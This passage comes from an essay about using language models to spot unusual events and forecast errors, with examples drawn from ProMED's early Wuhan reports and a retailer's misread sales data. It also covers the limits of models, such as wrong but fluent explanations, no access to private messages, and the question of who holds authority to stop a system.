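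When time is short, people have to decide beforehand what the system will do automatically. When there are too many cases, it helps to group those with the same cause, as Waymo can now do with dark traffic lights in a blackout.

### What language models can now supply

Language models with access to live information can already do part of this work. If a news site has reported the professor's accident, a model with search can find the report and revise the forecast. It can also read sources in many languages and check thousands of cases. These are large advantages over both a fixed formula and a person with 22 seconds per case.

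Models can also suggest what is causing an event. A current model could read the reports from Wuhan, compare them with SARS and list other diseases to rule out, much as ProMED's moderator did. Testing a model on those reports today would prove little, because its training data include the history of COVID-19. A fluent explanation can be wrong, and models given the same news about Iran in 2026 sometimes gave different explanations.

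A model can consider a system's purpose if someone has written it down or can explain it. The retailer's staff had never clearly defined what their forecasts meant, so a model with only the sales records would probably have treated the high numbers as errors.

An AI agent with access to email or a phone could also ask whether a line is live or an employer has just paid bonuses, but Pollack learned about Wuhan because a contact chose to write to her. A search can't find a private message, and an official who would speak frankly to a trusted colleague might not answer a machine. The authority to stop a system depends more on permission than on ability. An organisation could give an AI agent that authority now, but people would still have to decide how much harm a mistake could do and who would be responsible for it.

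A model is most useful as a second check when its errors differ from those of the person or system it is checking. Two models trained on much the same text may both rate the same true story as implausible.
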